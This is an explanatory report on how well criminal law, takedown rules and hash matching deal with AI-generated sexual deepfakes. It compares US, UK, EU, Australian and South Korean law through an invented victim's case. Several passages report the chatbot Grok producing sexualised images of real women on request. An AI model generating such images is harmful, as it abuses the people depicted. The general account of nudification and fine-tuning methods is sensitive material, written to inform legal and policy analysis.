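# Whether image-based abuse laws and hashing tools work against generated deepfakes

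## How sexual deepfakes differ from leaked photographs

A sexual deepfake is a generated or AI-altered image or video that shows a real, identifiable person nude or in a sexual act without their consent. It is one form of image-based sexual abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of a person without their consent, whether the images are real or generated. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) uses the same boundary, so an image can count as abuse before anyone posts it. Platforms and regulators call the images themselves non-consensual intimate imagery, or NCII. The press often calls sexual deepfakes "deepfake pornography", a phrase that activists reject because it suggests consent, as *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes. If the person shown is under 18, the image is child sexual abuse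 material and falls under separate, stricter law.

Most of the remedies open to victims date from when the typical case was a photograph leaked by a former partner. Lawmakers and platforms have since extended them to cover generated images. How far they can be extended depends on a few differences between leaked photographs and generated images.

### How people make them

The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit member who opened a forum in November 2017 for putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. This account comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), an early survey for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that worked on detecting such videos. The technique was face swapping, in which software lays one person's face over a performer's in existing footage. It remained the main method until about 2022, according to *Position* (Qiwei, Santo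 and colleagues, 2026).

A nudification tool is an app, website or bot that takes a photograph of a clothed person and uses a model to replace the clothes with an invented naked body. DeepNude, an early example, appeared in June 2019 and went offline within days after a critical news article, but other people kept repackaging and distributing the software. General-purpose chatbots can make similar images if their developers allow it. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did this on a large scale in the winter of 2025–26.

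The third method adapts an image generator to one person. The user takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machine, and trains it a little further on a few photographs of the victim. The model can then generate images of that person in whatever scene the user describes.

Making a sexual deepfake used to take some effort. One service that Ajder and colleagues found in 2019 needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing, and nearly all the women in the pornographic deepfakes they studied were actresses or musicians, who had plenty of footage online. According to Ding and colleagues, nudifying a picture now takes minutes and requires only a single image, so a profile photo is enough.

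### The remedies on offer

There are four kinds of remedy for image-based abuse. Criminal law punishes people who make, share or threaten to share an abusive image. Takedown rules require a platform to remove the image after a valid request. Under the usual form, called notice and takedown, the platform doesn't have to look for the image beforehand. Hash matching automates part of the search. Software computes a perceptual hash of an abusive picture, which is a short string of numbers that is similar for pictures that look alike, and compares every new upload with a list of these hashes. A picture whose hash is already on the list is called a known image. The fourth remedy is to prevent the images from being made. Developers can build safeguards into image generators, and lawmakers can put pressure on companies that supply nudification tools.

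### What a generated image changes

A sexual deepfake harms the person shown much as a leaked photograph does. Qiwei and colleagues separate harm to viewers, who may come to believe something false, from harm to the subject, which arises whether or not the picture fools anyone. Many makers already label their images as fake, but Ding and Suresh cite a study of public attitudes in which such labels did not make the videos seem any less wrong. So tools for telling real media from synthetic, though useful against a forged political speech, do little for the person shown in a sexual deepfake.

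Usually only a few people had a leaked photograph before it spread, so there are few suspects. Among women who contacted the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline in 2025, 53.2% of perpetrators were current or former partners, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. The victim of a leak often still has the file and can add its hash to a list before anyone posts it, although about 7% of the women who contacted the helpline had not known that anyone was taking the pictures. A sexual deepfake has no private original. It may have been made from a photograph the victim published herself, so everyone who can see her profile is a suspect, and she has nothing to hash until the deepfake reaches her.

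Sexual deepfakes are also cheap to make. For the online-safety organisation Internet Matters, Lai (2025), in *A year on*, tested three search engines and found 21 nudification sites on the first pages of results. Many offered some pictures free, and paid pictures cost as little as 10 cents. Some sites mentioned consent in their small print, but Lai found no step in the upload process that checked for it.

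Hash matching and takedown both depend on the difference between copies and variants. A copy is the same picture saved again, possibly resized, compressed, cropped or captioned. A variant is a new picture of the same person, made by running the generator again. Leaked photographs spread as copies. The person who leaks them has a limited number, and once a platform has identified them, it has a fair chance of recognising them when they are reposted. A generator can produce any number of variants at low cost. Two variants can differ in pose, background and body and share little besides the face, in which case the hash of one does not help find the other.

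Deepfake makers produce many pictures of the same person. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) reports that MrDeepFakes, a large site that has since shut, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people in November 2023, or about eleven each. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material, also see makers generating large sets of images of one child, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Sets of real photographs can also be large. The Revenge Porn Helpline, which deals mostly with real photographs, reported an average of 10.9 images for each woman in 2025. The difference is that a set of deepfakes can keep growing after every picture in it has been taken down, which is one reason Ding and Suresh find takedown insufficient.

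Another weakness of takedown is that somebody has to request it. The helpline took 4,390 direct contacts in 2025, and only 63 reports concerned the sharing of synthetic sexual images, up from 58 the year before. Mortimer thinks this number is far too low to reflect the real harm to adults, because makers often want the approval of their peers, and the woman in the picture never learns that it exists.

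A survey for the British police weakly supports that reading. Of 1,700 people, 5% had made a deepfake of some kind, and 34% of those had made a sexual one of somebody they knew, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council press release *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025). That is only about 29 people, but a rate of 29 in 1,700 would still mean that 63 reports a year are far from complete.

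Sexual deepfakes depend on more technology than leaked photographs, which works in the victim's favour because a company that sees a request to make a deepfake can refuse it. A leak requires a camera, a person and somewhere to post. A deepfake also requires a trained model, and usually a tool that somebody operates and charges for. Ding and colleagues map eleven categories of technology that contribute, from training data to payment processors. But if the maker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company sees the request.

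### How common the abuse is

The most regular counts are of child sexual abuse material. In 2025 the IWF recorded 449,298 such images, of which 4,586, or 1%, were AI-generated. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the year's AI total, including videos, at 8,029, up 14% on 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 AI images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. The rise is 38% if measured against the 4,586 in the IWF's own yearly data. The half-year figure excludes video, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's coverage.

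These counts cover only images that analysts found and judged to be realistic and criminal under UK law. They are weak evidence of how much exists elsewhere, and because the test for inclusion is realism, some of the images may show no real child. A smaller count comes closer to measuring sexual deepfakes in the strict sense, because it comes from children who recognised their own faces. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) reports that Report Remove, a service through which under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 reports contained illegal material. The count depends on the child's belief that the picture is fake, and it includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

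The evidence for adults is mainly an estimate from SWGfL, the charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline. SWGfL's *The Scale of Non-Consensual Intimate Image (NCII) Abuse* puts the number of women in the UK who suffer such abuse each year at 369,272, or 1.42%. It multiplies 26,064,118 adult women by 8.3%, the share who experience gender-based violence in a year according to the police chiefs, and then by 17%, the share of such cases that involve NCII according to the charity Refuge. (The percentages as printed give a product nearer 368,000.) Nobody asked a sample of women whether this had happened to them, and the method assumes that Refuge's 17% holds for the women in the police figure. The result also includes both leaked photographs and generated ones, so it is not a count of deepfake victims. The British government is still collecting its own evidence on how common such behaviour is. The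 Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026), dated 2 December, uses a broad definition that includes images with no intimate content.

Several of the better-known statistics deserve less trust than they get. The claim that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic comes from Ajder and colleagues, who found 14,678 deepfake videos in 2019. Of these, 13,254 were on sites dedicated to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, together 96% of the total. A search that relies on such sites will find mostly pornography. The newer claim, that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic and 99% of victims are women, comes from a 2023 study of 95,820 videos by what Euronews (2023) describes as a website about online identity fraud.

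Politicians in Northern Ireland quoted both sets of figures in January 2026. FactCheckNI judged the claims supported by evidence, which seems generous. It confirmed that the numbers appear in the two reports and noted that both firms had searched deepfake forums and pornography sites, but it did not treat that as a flaw. Researchers including Qiwei and colleagues also repeat the 98% figure, and Lai extends it from videos to still images, which the 2023 study did not count.

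Percentage rises need the same care. The police press release gives an increase of 1,780% in sexual deepfakes between 2019 and 2024 without explaining its method. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reports a 26,362% rise in AI videos of child abuse. That figure is correct, but it starts from 13 videos in 2024, so the 3,440 that analysts found in 2025 is the more useful number. The claim that victims are overwhelmingly female is much safer, because counts from quite different sources agree. Women appeared in 98.9% of the images that the helpline reported for removal in 2025, and girls in 97% of the AI-generated images in the IWF's count.

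### A running case

This report applies each remedy to an invented case. Joanne, 34, has a public profile on a large social platform, with a photo of herself at a friend's wedding. A man who knows her slightly saves the photo and uploads it to a nudification tool, which returns twenty pictures. He posts one on the same platform, where a stranger crops and reposts it. He sends a second to a private group and keeps the other eighteen on his phone. A month later he uses the tool to make more.

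The twenty pictures are variants of one another, as are the later ones, but the stranger's cropped repost is a copy. Joanne hears about the first post from a colleague and finds the repost herself. She does not know who made the picture, and nothing on the platform would lead her to the private group or the eighteen pictures on the phone.

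## What the law counts as an intimate image of a person

The tool generated the naked body in Joanne's pictures and attached it to her face, so the pictures reveal nothing she had kept private. Legislators have therefore had to change definitions they originally wrote for private photographs.

### Why the first statutes missed deepfakes

In 2015 England and Wales made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph or film of someone without their consent and with intent to cause them distress. Under section 35 of the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, an altered picture did not count if "it is only private or sexual by virtue of the alteration or combination". Joanne's wedding photo was neither private nor sexual until the tool altered it, so this clause would have excluded all twenty pictures.

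Different wording in the law excluded deepfakes made by other methods. According to the official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, the offence did not cover a face swap because the victim was in the sexual scene only as a result of the merging. A picture generated entirely by computer did not count as a "photograph", since the offence required some element captured by a camera. The drafters evidently considered manipulated images and chose to exclude them. In the US the gap seems to have been less deliberate. According to *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, a page by RAINN, an American anti-sexual-violence organisation, early state laws did not deal with manipulated images because the technology to make realistic ones was not yet accessible.

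The intent requirement was another obstacle because, according to the notes, the fact that distress naturally followed from the disclosure did not by itself prove the required intention. A man who posted Joanne's picture to impress a private group, and hoped she would never hear of it, would have had a good defence.

US federal law had similar problems. Since 2022 people have been able to sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them without consent. The U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* defines such an image largely by a list of body parts. These are the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipple "of an identifiable individual", but the ones in Joanne's pictures don't belong to any real person.

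Some laws also depend on how the publisher got the picture. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the US federal law of May 2025, publishing a real intimate photograph of an adult is still an offence only if the publisher knew, or should have known, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the photograph was taken or obtained. Joanne posed for her photo at a friend's wedding and put it on a public profile, so that test would have been hard to meet in her case.

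### What the newer definitions cover

Congress wrote a separate offence for what the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls a "digital forgery". Here the lack of consent to publication replaces the expectation of privacy. A picture is a digital forgery if it meets four conditions:

- It is an "intimate visual depiction", as the 2022 law defines that term.
- It shows an identifiable individual, meaning someone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic appears in connection with it.
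- Somebody made it with software or other technology, which includes altering a real photograph.
- A reasonable person who views it as a whole would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that this offence took effect as soon as the Act became law. For adults, the picture must also not show something that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, or a matter of public concern, and publishing it must cause harm or be intended to. Joanne showed her face and her dress in public but not a naked body, so the limit on voluntary exposure doesn't help the man who posted the picture. That limit is harder to apply to a performer who sells nude pictures of herself, because "what is depicted" could mean nudity in general or the particular invented scene.

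If the borrowed definition literally requires a body part to be "of" the victim, hardly any deepfake is an intimate visual depiction, and the new offence covers almost nothing. Courts will presumably avoid that reading for the offence, but whether the 2022 right to sue covers deepfakes remains open. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* explains how each side could use the new Act. Congress created separate offences for real and forged images and did not add forgeries to the 2022 law, which suggests that the right to sue covers only real ones. On the other hand, the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the older term included forgeries all along. S. 1837, a bill that has passed the Senate, would settle the question by adding digital forgeries to the right to sue.

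The same ambiguity affects takedown. The section of the Act that requires platforms to remove images refers only to intimate visual depictions, not digital forgeries. If the older term includes generated images, platforms may have to remove them even if they don't look real.

In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 repealed the 2015 offence and added new ones to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new offences, in force since 31 January 2024, cover a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. Under section 66A of the 2003 Act, an image made or altered by computer graphics counts as a photograph if it looks like one. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove whether a picture is real or generated.

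Section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* defines "intimate state" more broadly than the American list of body parts. It covers sexual acts, anything else a reasonable person would consider sexual, using the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. "Exposed" includes body parts visible through wet or transparent clothing, covered only by underwear, or hidden behind something no larger than underwear, such as an emoji. The main exclusion is anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", although breastfeeding is still protected.

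The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* uses the same list for a newer offence of creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult, which has been in force since 6 February 2026. The image must appear to be a photograph or film of the person. Editing a real photograph counts only if the result shows a person or something intimate that the original did not. Removing the clothes from someone in a holiday photo therefore counts, but brightening a nude photo does not. When the government presented its version of the offence to the House of Lords in February 2025, the minister said that it covered a broader list of images than the original proposal and that the maker's purpose would be irrelevant, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025).

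The list still leaves out some degrading images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains a separate offence of sharing a picture of a person that has, or appears to have, semen on it, even if the person is fully clothed. That offence did not take effect when the Act became law. The Act amends section 66D but does not widen the definition of "intimate state".

US states have mostly built on older laws. All fifty had passed laws against NCII by June 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Nonconsensual pornography (revenge porn) laws in the United States*. *Automating Harm* (McRho, 2026), a policy paper comparing the fifty states, separates traditional "revenge porn" statutes from those expanded to cover digital manipulation. California expanded its statute, whereas Louisiana passed standalone deepfake laws, as WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes.

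The number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in the first half of 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). It reached 46 by 9 January 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present*. 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* gives a higher figure of 48, but it includes deepfake laws of any kind, including those on elections.

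The count of 46 states includes those whose laws cover only child sexual abuse material, and just 18 states had laws on both children and adults. The number that specifically protect an adult such as Joanne is therefore between 18 and 46. Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, writes that at least 45 states prohibit NCII deepfakes, but doesn't separate laws that protect adults from those that protect children.

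### Hard cases

Joanne's pictures clearly count as intimate images under both the federal Act and the law of England and Wales, provided they look real. Small changes to the facts would make this less certain.

| Case | TAKE IT DOWN Act ("digital forgery") | England and Wales ("appears to show") |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented body under a real face | Inside, if realistic | Inside |
| Generated bikini | Probably outside, because a bikini covers the listed body parts; unclear if the pose is sexual | Probably outside for ordinary swimwear, inside for underwear; unclear if the pose is sexual |
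| See-through clothing | Unclear: the law does not define "uncovered" | Inside: the statute names transparent clothing |
| Realistic image labelled as fake | Unclear: the label may or may not be part of the picture "viewed as a whole" | Inside: it still looks like a photograph |
| Drawing or cartoon | Outside: nobody would mistake it for a photograph | Outside: it does not look like a photograph |
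| Lookalike | A real photograph of a lookalike is outside; a generated lookalike is unclear and depends on the word "likeness" | Inside, if the picture appears to show the victim |
| Victim recognisable only to friends | Probably inside: even a birthmark can identify someone | Probably inside, but the text does not say to whom the picture must "appear" to show the victim |

The entry on lookalikes for England and Wales is based on the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act* (2024), a circular to the police that gives the example of a photograph of the victim's identical twin. As guidance, the circular does not bind courts, but its interpretation fits the words "appears to show".

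Whether bikini images count as intimate became a practical question in January 2026, when users were asking Grok for pictures of women in swimwear. In *Grok around and find out. Or not*, the barrister Peykova (2026) argues that the sharing offence would cover a woman edited into underwear or into an outfit of dental floss, which one user had requested. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, thinks many of the Grok images meet the definition. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University who has worked on such legislation, warned in Big Issue that some might not. These views are compatible because much depends on what people ordinarily see in public, which includes bikinis on a beach but not dental floss worn as clothing. A bikini picture in a sexual pose is harder to classify because the clothing is ordinary.

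A US prosecutor would have to argue that the bikini picture shows "sexually explicit conduct", a phrase the Congressional Research Service includes in its account of the Act's definition. The phrase comes from the laws on child sexual abuse material, where it includes a lascivious exhibition of the genitals or pubic area. Congress confirmed in 1994 that such an exhibition does not require nudity, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Whether a court would apply this reading to adults is uncertain. If a court would not, the man in Joanne's case could have avoided the federal offence by asking the tool for a bikini instead.

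The two laws differ more on labelled images. A maker can escape the federal offence by writing "AI" in the corner if the label counts as part of the picture, but not if only the realism of the image counts. The wording of the Act allows either reading. Many makers already label their images, so the first reading would exclude many images from the offence. If a tool leaves visible errors in the anatomy, its output could also fall outside the federal definition, although the victim's colleagues would still recognise her.

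The tests for whether a person is identifiable also differ slightly. Under the 2022 right to sue, a person can be identifiable from "information displayed in connection with the visual depiction", such as a name in a caption. The TAKE IT DOWN Act omits those words. If someone posts a headless nude with Joanne's full name underneath, a prosecutor would have to argue that the name is a "distinguishing characteristic".

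Victims whose pictures fall outside these definitions may still have a civil claim. In England, the MP Jess Asato is suing xAI over Grok images of her, including one in a bikini. Gadget Review's *UK Lawmaker Sues Musk's xAI Over Grok Deepfake Bikini Images* reports that she relies on data protection law and misuse of private information, neither of which requires the image to show an intimate state. Her lawyer says the core question is whether a picture designed to look like her is legally a picture "of" her, which xAI reportedly disputes. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that she also invokes the new creation offence and wants an order making xAI delete the images and stop Grok from generating more. In the US, the nearest equivalent is the right of publicity, which protects a person's name and likeness. Louk notes that it has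 traditionally dealt with commercial exploitation and that its scope varies by state.

### The free-speech argument

Broader definitions catch more abuse but also more speech that the US Constitution may protect. The case against them runs as follows:

1. Courts have upheld laws against leaked intimate photographs because those laws protect private facts. A deepfake discloses no private fact.
2. What remains is the complaint that the picture is false, and false speech is not unprotected merely because it is false.
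3. Satirists and artists use real people's likenesses, sometimes in sexual scenes, so a ban on sexual deepfakes would catch some of them.
4. Such a ban therefore restricts protected speech because of its content, and it must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The state has to show a compelling interest and a law tailored narrowly to it.

The claim about private facts describes the existing rulings fairly well. The supreme courts of Vermont, in *State v. VanBuren* (2019), and Minnesota, in *State v. Casillas* (2020), both upheld NCII laws under strict scrutiny and relied heavily on privacy, but the cases concerned real images. Defenders of deepfake laws reply that privacy includes control over who sees you in a sexual scene, even if the scene never took place. English law already tends to support this view. Peykova cites *McKennitt v Ash*, where the Court of Appeal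 held in 2006 that information can be private whether it is true or false, though she adds that the position on deepfakes is not fully settled. The reply convincingly describes what happened to Joanne. She never chose to appear naked in front of strangers, and it makes little difference to her that the body is invented. An American court would still have to accept this wider idea of privacy as a compelling interest.

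On falsity, opponents can cite *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. They can also cite a federal judge's decision in October 2024 to block enforcement of one of California's election deepfake laws, as Ballotpedia notes. But *Alvarez* left room for laws against falsehoods that do specific harm, such as fraud and defamation, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act follows that pattern by requiring a realistic image and either actual harm or intent to cause it. The realism test strengthens the Act in court, but it also makes it unclear whether the Act covers labelled fakes. If the wrong is the insult to a person's dignity, it should not matter whether anyone believes the picture. English law is closer to that view because its test is only whether the image looks like a photograph.

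The satire objection draws on *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The magazine had printed a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. The Supreme Court protected it, partly because no reasonable reader would have taken it as fact. The federal law is drafted narrowly enough to meet much of this objection. Its definition excludes cartoons and crude collages, and the offence does not apply if "what is depicted" is a matter of public concern. A realistic sexual image of a politician is harder to classify, because its political point may be a matter of public concern even though the invented scene is not. The pictures of Joanne are not satire, but her abuser might still raise the objection, because US courts sometimes let a defendant challenge a law for restricting too much speech by other people.

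A separate free-speech challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools concerns the supply of software. The federal Act, which deals with the images themselves, is easiest to defend in a case like Joanne's, where the picture is realistic, the victim is a private person and the harm is provable, and most vulnerable when applied to labelled images of public figures.

British courts balance the right to privacy against freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. Peykova, a barrister, considers the balance "hardly a close call" for sexual deepfakes, though this is an opinion and not a ruling. The creation offence includes a defence of reasonable excuse, and the government has until February 2028 to publish a review of how that defence works.

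### Why images of minors follow other rules

Consent and privacy matter little in the law on sexual images of children, because a child cannot validly consent to the making of such images. For generated images, US law distinguishes between those of real children and those of invented ones.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. It reasoned that the state may ban real child sexual abuse material because making it harms a child, which is not true of a picture of a child who does not exist. The ruling did not address a separate provision on pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Under the U.S. Code, a child is identifiable if people can recognise an actual person by face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, and prosecutors do not need to prove the child's name. In *United States v. Hotaling*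 (2011), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution does not protect such pictures. The defendant had put girls' faces on the bodies of adult women, and the court held that this harmed the real girls. The same reasoning applies to a nudified photograph of a schoolgirl.

When the children in the images are invented, prosecutors can use a law against obscene images of child sexual abuse. OpenJurist's *18 USC 1466A* shows that the law explicitly covers computer-generated pictures. Obscenity is a narrow category of sexual material that the First Amendment does not protect, but a 1969 Supreme Court ruling, *Stanley v. Georgia*, protects private possession of obscene material at home. In February 2025, a federal district court in Wisconsin applied that protection to AI-generated images in *United States v. Anderegg* but let the distribution charge proceed. Louk, who reports the case in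 a footnote, also writes that the federal laws apply whether or not the images show actual children. The statutes are worded that broadly, but *Anderegg* suggests that the ban on private possession may be unconstitutional when the children are invented.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers some images that these laws miss. A nude picture of a child does not always show "sexually explicit conduct" as federal law defines it. The Act makes it a crime to publish a realistic fake nude of a child if the publisher intends to humiliate, harass or otherwise abuse the child, or to arouse anyone sexually. The Act's limits relating to public concern and voluntary exposure do not apply to these images, and prosecutors do not have to prove that publication caused harm.

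In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers computer-made images that look like photographs of children, even if the child is invented. It calls them "pseudo-photographs" and applies the same offences to them as to real photographs. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service interprets "making" such an image broadly enough that it can include receiving one through social media. The adult creation offence applies if the main impression is of someone aged 18 or over, so it can cover a nudified picture of a 17-year-old who looks like an adult. If the tool had made Joanne, who is 34, look fifteen, her picture would fall under the law on child images.

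## Which acts are crimes, and how often offenders are caught

A picture that meets the legal definition involves a crime only if somebody does something the law forbids, such as making it, keeping it, sending it to friends, publishing it or threatening to post it. Early laws concentrated on sharing because the victim of a leaked photograph often agreed to the picture, and the wrong started when someone shared it. With a deepfake, the wrong starts when the tool generates the picture. Eighteen of Joanne's twenty pictures never leave the man's phone, so a law against sharing doesn't cover them.

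### Publishing and private sharing

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a digital forgery online. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child, and the offence has been in force since 19 May 2025. The Act doesn't define "publish". Posting a picture on a large platform clearly counts, but sending one to a private group might not. A defence lawyer would argue that publishing means making something public, and a prosecutor could answer that in defamation law, telling one other person is enough.

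In England and Wales, section 66B of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes it a crime to share an intimate image without consent, including by private message. The offence applies whatever the person's motive and carries up to six months in prison. The maximum rises to two years if the person meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or shared the image for anyone's sexual gratification. A man who posts a woman's intimate image without her consent to impress his friends therefore commits at least the lesser offence.

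Since 3 September 2024, section 474.17A of Australia's federal Criminal Code has made it a crime to send sexual material of an adult by phone or internet while knowing that the person does not consent, or being reckless about whether they do. The maximum sentence is six years in prison, or seven if the sender also created or altered the material. In South Korea, Article 14-2 of the special act on sexual crimes sets a maximum of seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, roughly $35,000, for making or distributing a sexual deepfake. The maximum prison term was five years until 16 October 2024.

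The European Union sets minimum rules and leaves the rest to its member states. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, gives them until 14 June 2027 to comply. Article 5 requires them to make it a crime to produce or alter a picture and then make it "accessible to the public", if this is likely to cause serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least one year.

The minimum that member states must criminalise is narrow for generated pictures. The picture has to make the person appear to be engaged in "sexually explicit activities", so a nudified photo in which Joanne is simply standing there may not qualify. The clause also describes one person who both produces and publishes the picture, which fits the man better than the stranger who cropped and reposted his picture. Member states can go further, so a victim's protection depends on whether her own state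 has done so.

### Threats

An abuser no longer needs a real compromising photograph to threaten to post one, because he can make one or pretend that he has. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the picture exists to convict him of making the threat under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*. The maximum sentence is two years.

US federal law also punishes threats, if the purpose is to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for threatening to publish a real intimate picture of an adult and 18 months for a forged one. This distinction is odd, since the victim may have no way of knowing which kind the person making the threat has. The EU directive covers only threats meant to coerce someone. South Korea sets a minimum sentence of one year for threatening someone with a sexual deepfake.

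Nobody has threatened Joanne. If the man sent her one of the eighteen pictures and threatened to post it, he would commit a federal crime in the US, even though he could lawfully keep the picture if he made no threat.

### Making and requesting

Creating a sexual deepfake of an adult became a crime in England and Wales on 6 February 2026. Parliament had passed the offence in June 2025, but it was not yet in force when the Grok images appeared that winter. In *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, Davies-Jones (2026) told the chair of the House of Commons Justice Committee on 15 January that she had signed the regulations to bring the offence into force that day, and referred to intense public concern.

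The maximum penalty is six months in prison, and only a magistrates' court can try the case. Prosecutions there must normally start within six months of the offence, which would have ruled out many cases because the victim may not learn of the picture until a year later, if at all. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* therefore allows up to three years from the offence, provided the prosecution starts within six months of the prosecutor having enough evidence.

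The 2025 Act also makes it easier for a court to confiscate the pictures. It treats them, and any device containing them, as things used to commit the crime, so a court can order the offender to give them up. Courts had rarely made such orders in intimate image cases. The Guardian reported in early 2025 that only three of 98 cases that had ended in magistrates' courts over six months led to one.

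A separate offence covers asking someone else to make a picture, even if nobody makes it and wherever in the world the recipient is. This suits cases where men post a colleague's photograph on a forum and ask a more skilled member to digitally undress her. It fits Joanne's case less well, because a request has to be addressed or available to a person and the man used an automated tool, so the natural charge for him is the creation offence.

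South Korea had punished the making of sexual deepfakes since 2020, but prosecutors had to prove that the maker intended to distribute them. The October 2024 amendment removed that requirement. US federal law, the EU directive and Australian federal law do not punish someone for making a deepfake of an adult and keeping it, although the Australian state of Victoria has had an offence of producing intimate images since 2023.

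One argument against the creation offence is that it punishes something close to a private fantasy. If the man never shows the pictures to anyone, Joanne is not humiliated and her colleagues think no differently of her. But unlike a fantasy, a realistic picture on his phone can easily be forwarded to a group chat. The offence also gives police a charge when they can prove that the man made the pictures but not that he was behind the account that posted one.

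### Possessing and viewing

South Korea is the only one of the five with a general offence of possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes of adults. Since October 2024, anyone who possesses, buys, stores or watches one has faced up to three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won. There, the members of the private group who opened Joanne's second picture would be suspects as well as witnesses. In the other four, viewing a sexual deepfake of an adult is not an offence unless a separate law applies, such as England's ban on possessing extreme pornography.

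Possession matters much more when the victim is a child. In September 2026 a man in Utah was sentenced to five years in prison because police found digitally altered sexual images of children on his phone, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026).

Making it a crime to view sexual deepfakes would cover the people whose demand keeps deepfake sites running. It would also cover very many people, some of whom may not realise that an image is generated or that the person shown objects to it. Police would have to choose a few of them to pursue, and it is hard to see on what basis.

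### Which of Joanne's pictures are crimes

The table covers a case in which everything happens in one place, the man acts today, and the pictures look real and show Joanne naked but not in a sexual act.

| What happens | US federal law | England and Wales | EU minimum, from June 2027 | Australian federal law | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man posts the first picture | Crime if it harms her or he means it to | Crime | Doubtful: no sexual activity shown | Crime | Crime |
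| A stranger crops and reposts it | Crime on the same condition | Crime, unless he reasonably believes she consents | More doubtful: he did not produce it | Crime if he is at least reckless about consent | Crime |
| The man sends the second to a private group | Unclear: depends on "publish" | Crime | Doubtful, and the group may not be "the public" | Crime | Crime |
| He makes and keeps the other eighteen | No crime | Crime | No crime | No crime, though Victoria has a state offence | Crime |
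| Group members look at the second | No crime | No crime | No crime | No crime | Crime |

In England and Wales and in South Korea, all twenty pictures are evidence of a crime. Under US federal law, one clearly is and a second may be. If a US court convicted him of publishing the first picture, it would have to order him to forfeit property he had used for the crime. He would probably lose the phone and the other eighteen pictures with it, but he could not be punished for making them.

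### Prosecutions in the United States

Federal prosecutors had charged three people under the TAKE IT DOWN Act by mid-July 2026, fourteen months after it became law, according to Beck's *Fake Images and Real Victims*, in the newsletter Court Watch. One of them, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April and was believed to be the first person convicted under the Act, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*.

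Between December 2024 and June 2025, Strahler used real and generated nude images to harass at least six women. He sent one victim's co-workers a generated video showing her having sex with her father, and demanded nude photographs from the women's mothers. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone. He put the faces of local boys into sexual videos and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse.

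404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026. WHIO-TV reports that the sentence covers cyberstalking and obscene images of children as well as publishing deepfakes. His conviction for publishing forgeries of adults carried at most two years, so at least 13 of the 15 years must rest on the other charges. Most of his campaign took place before the Take It Down Act existed. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to decide what "publish" means.

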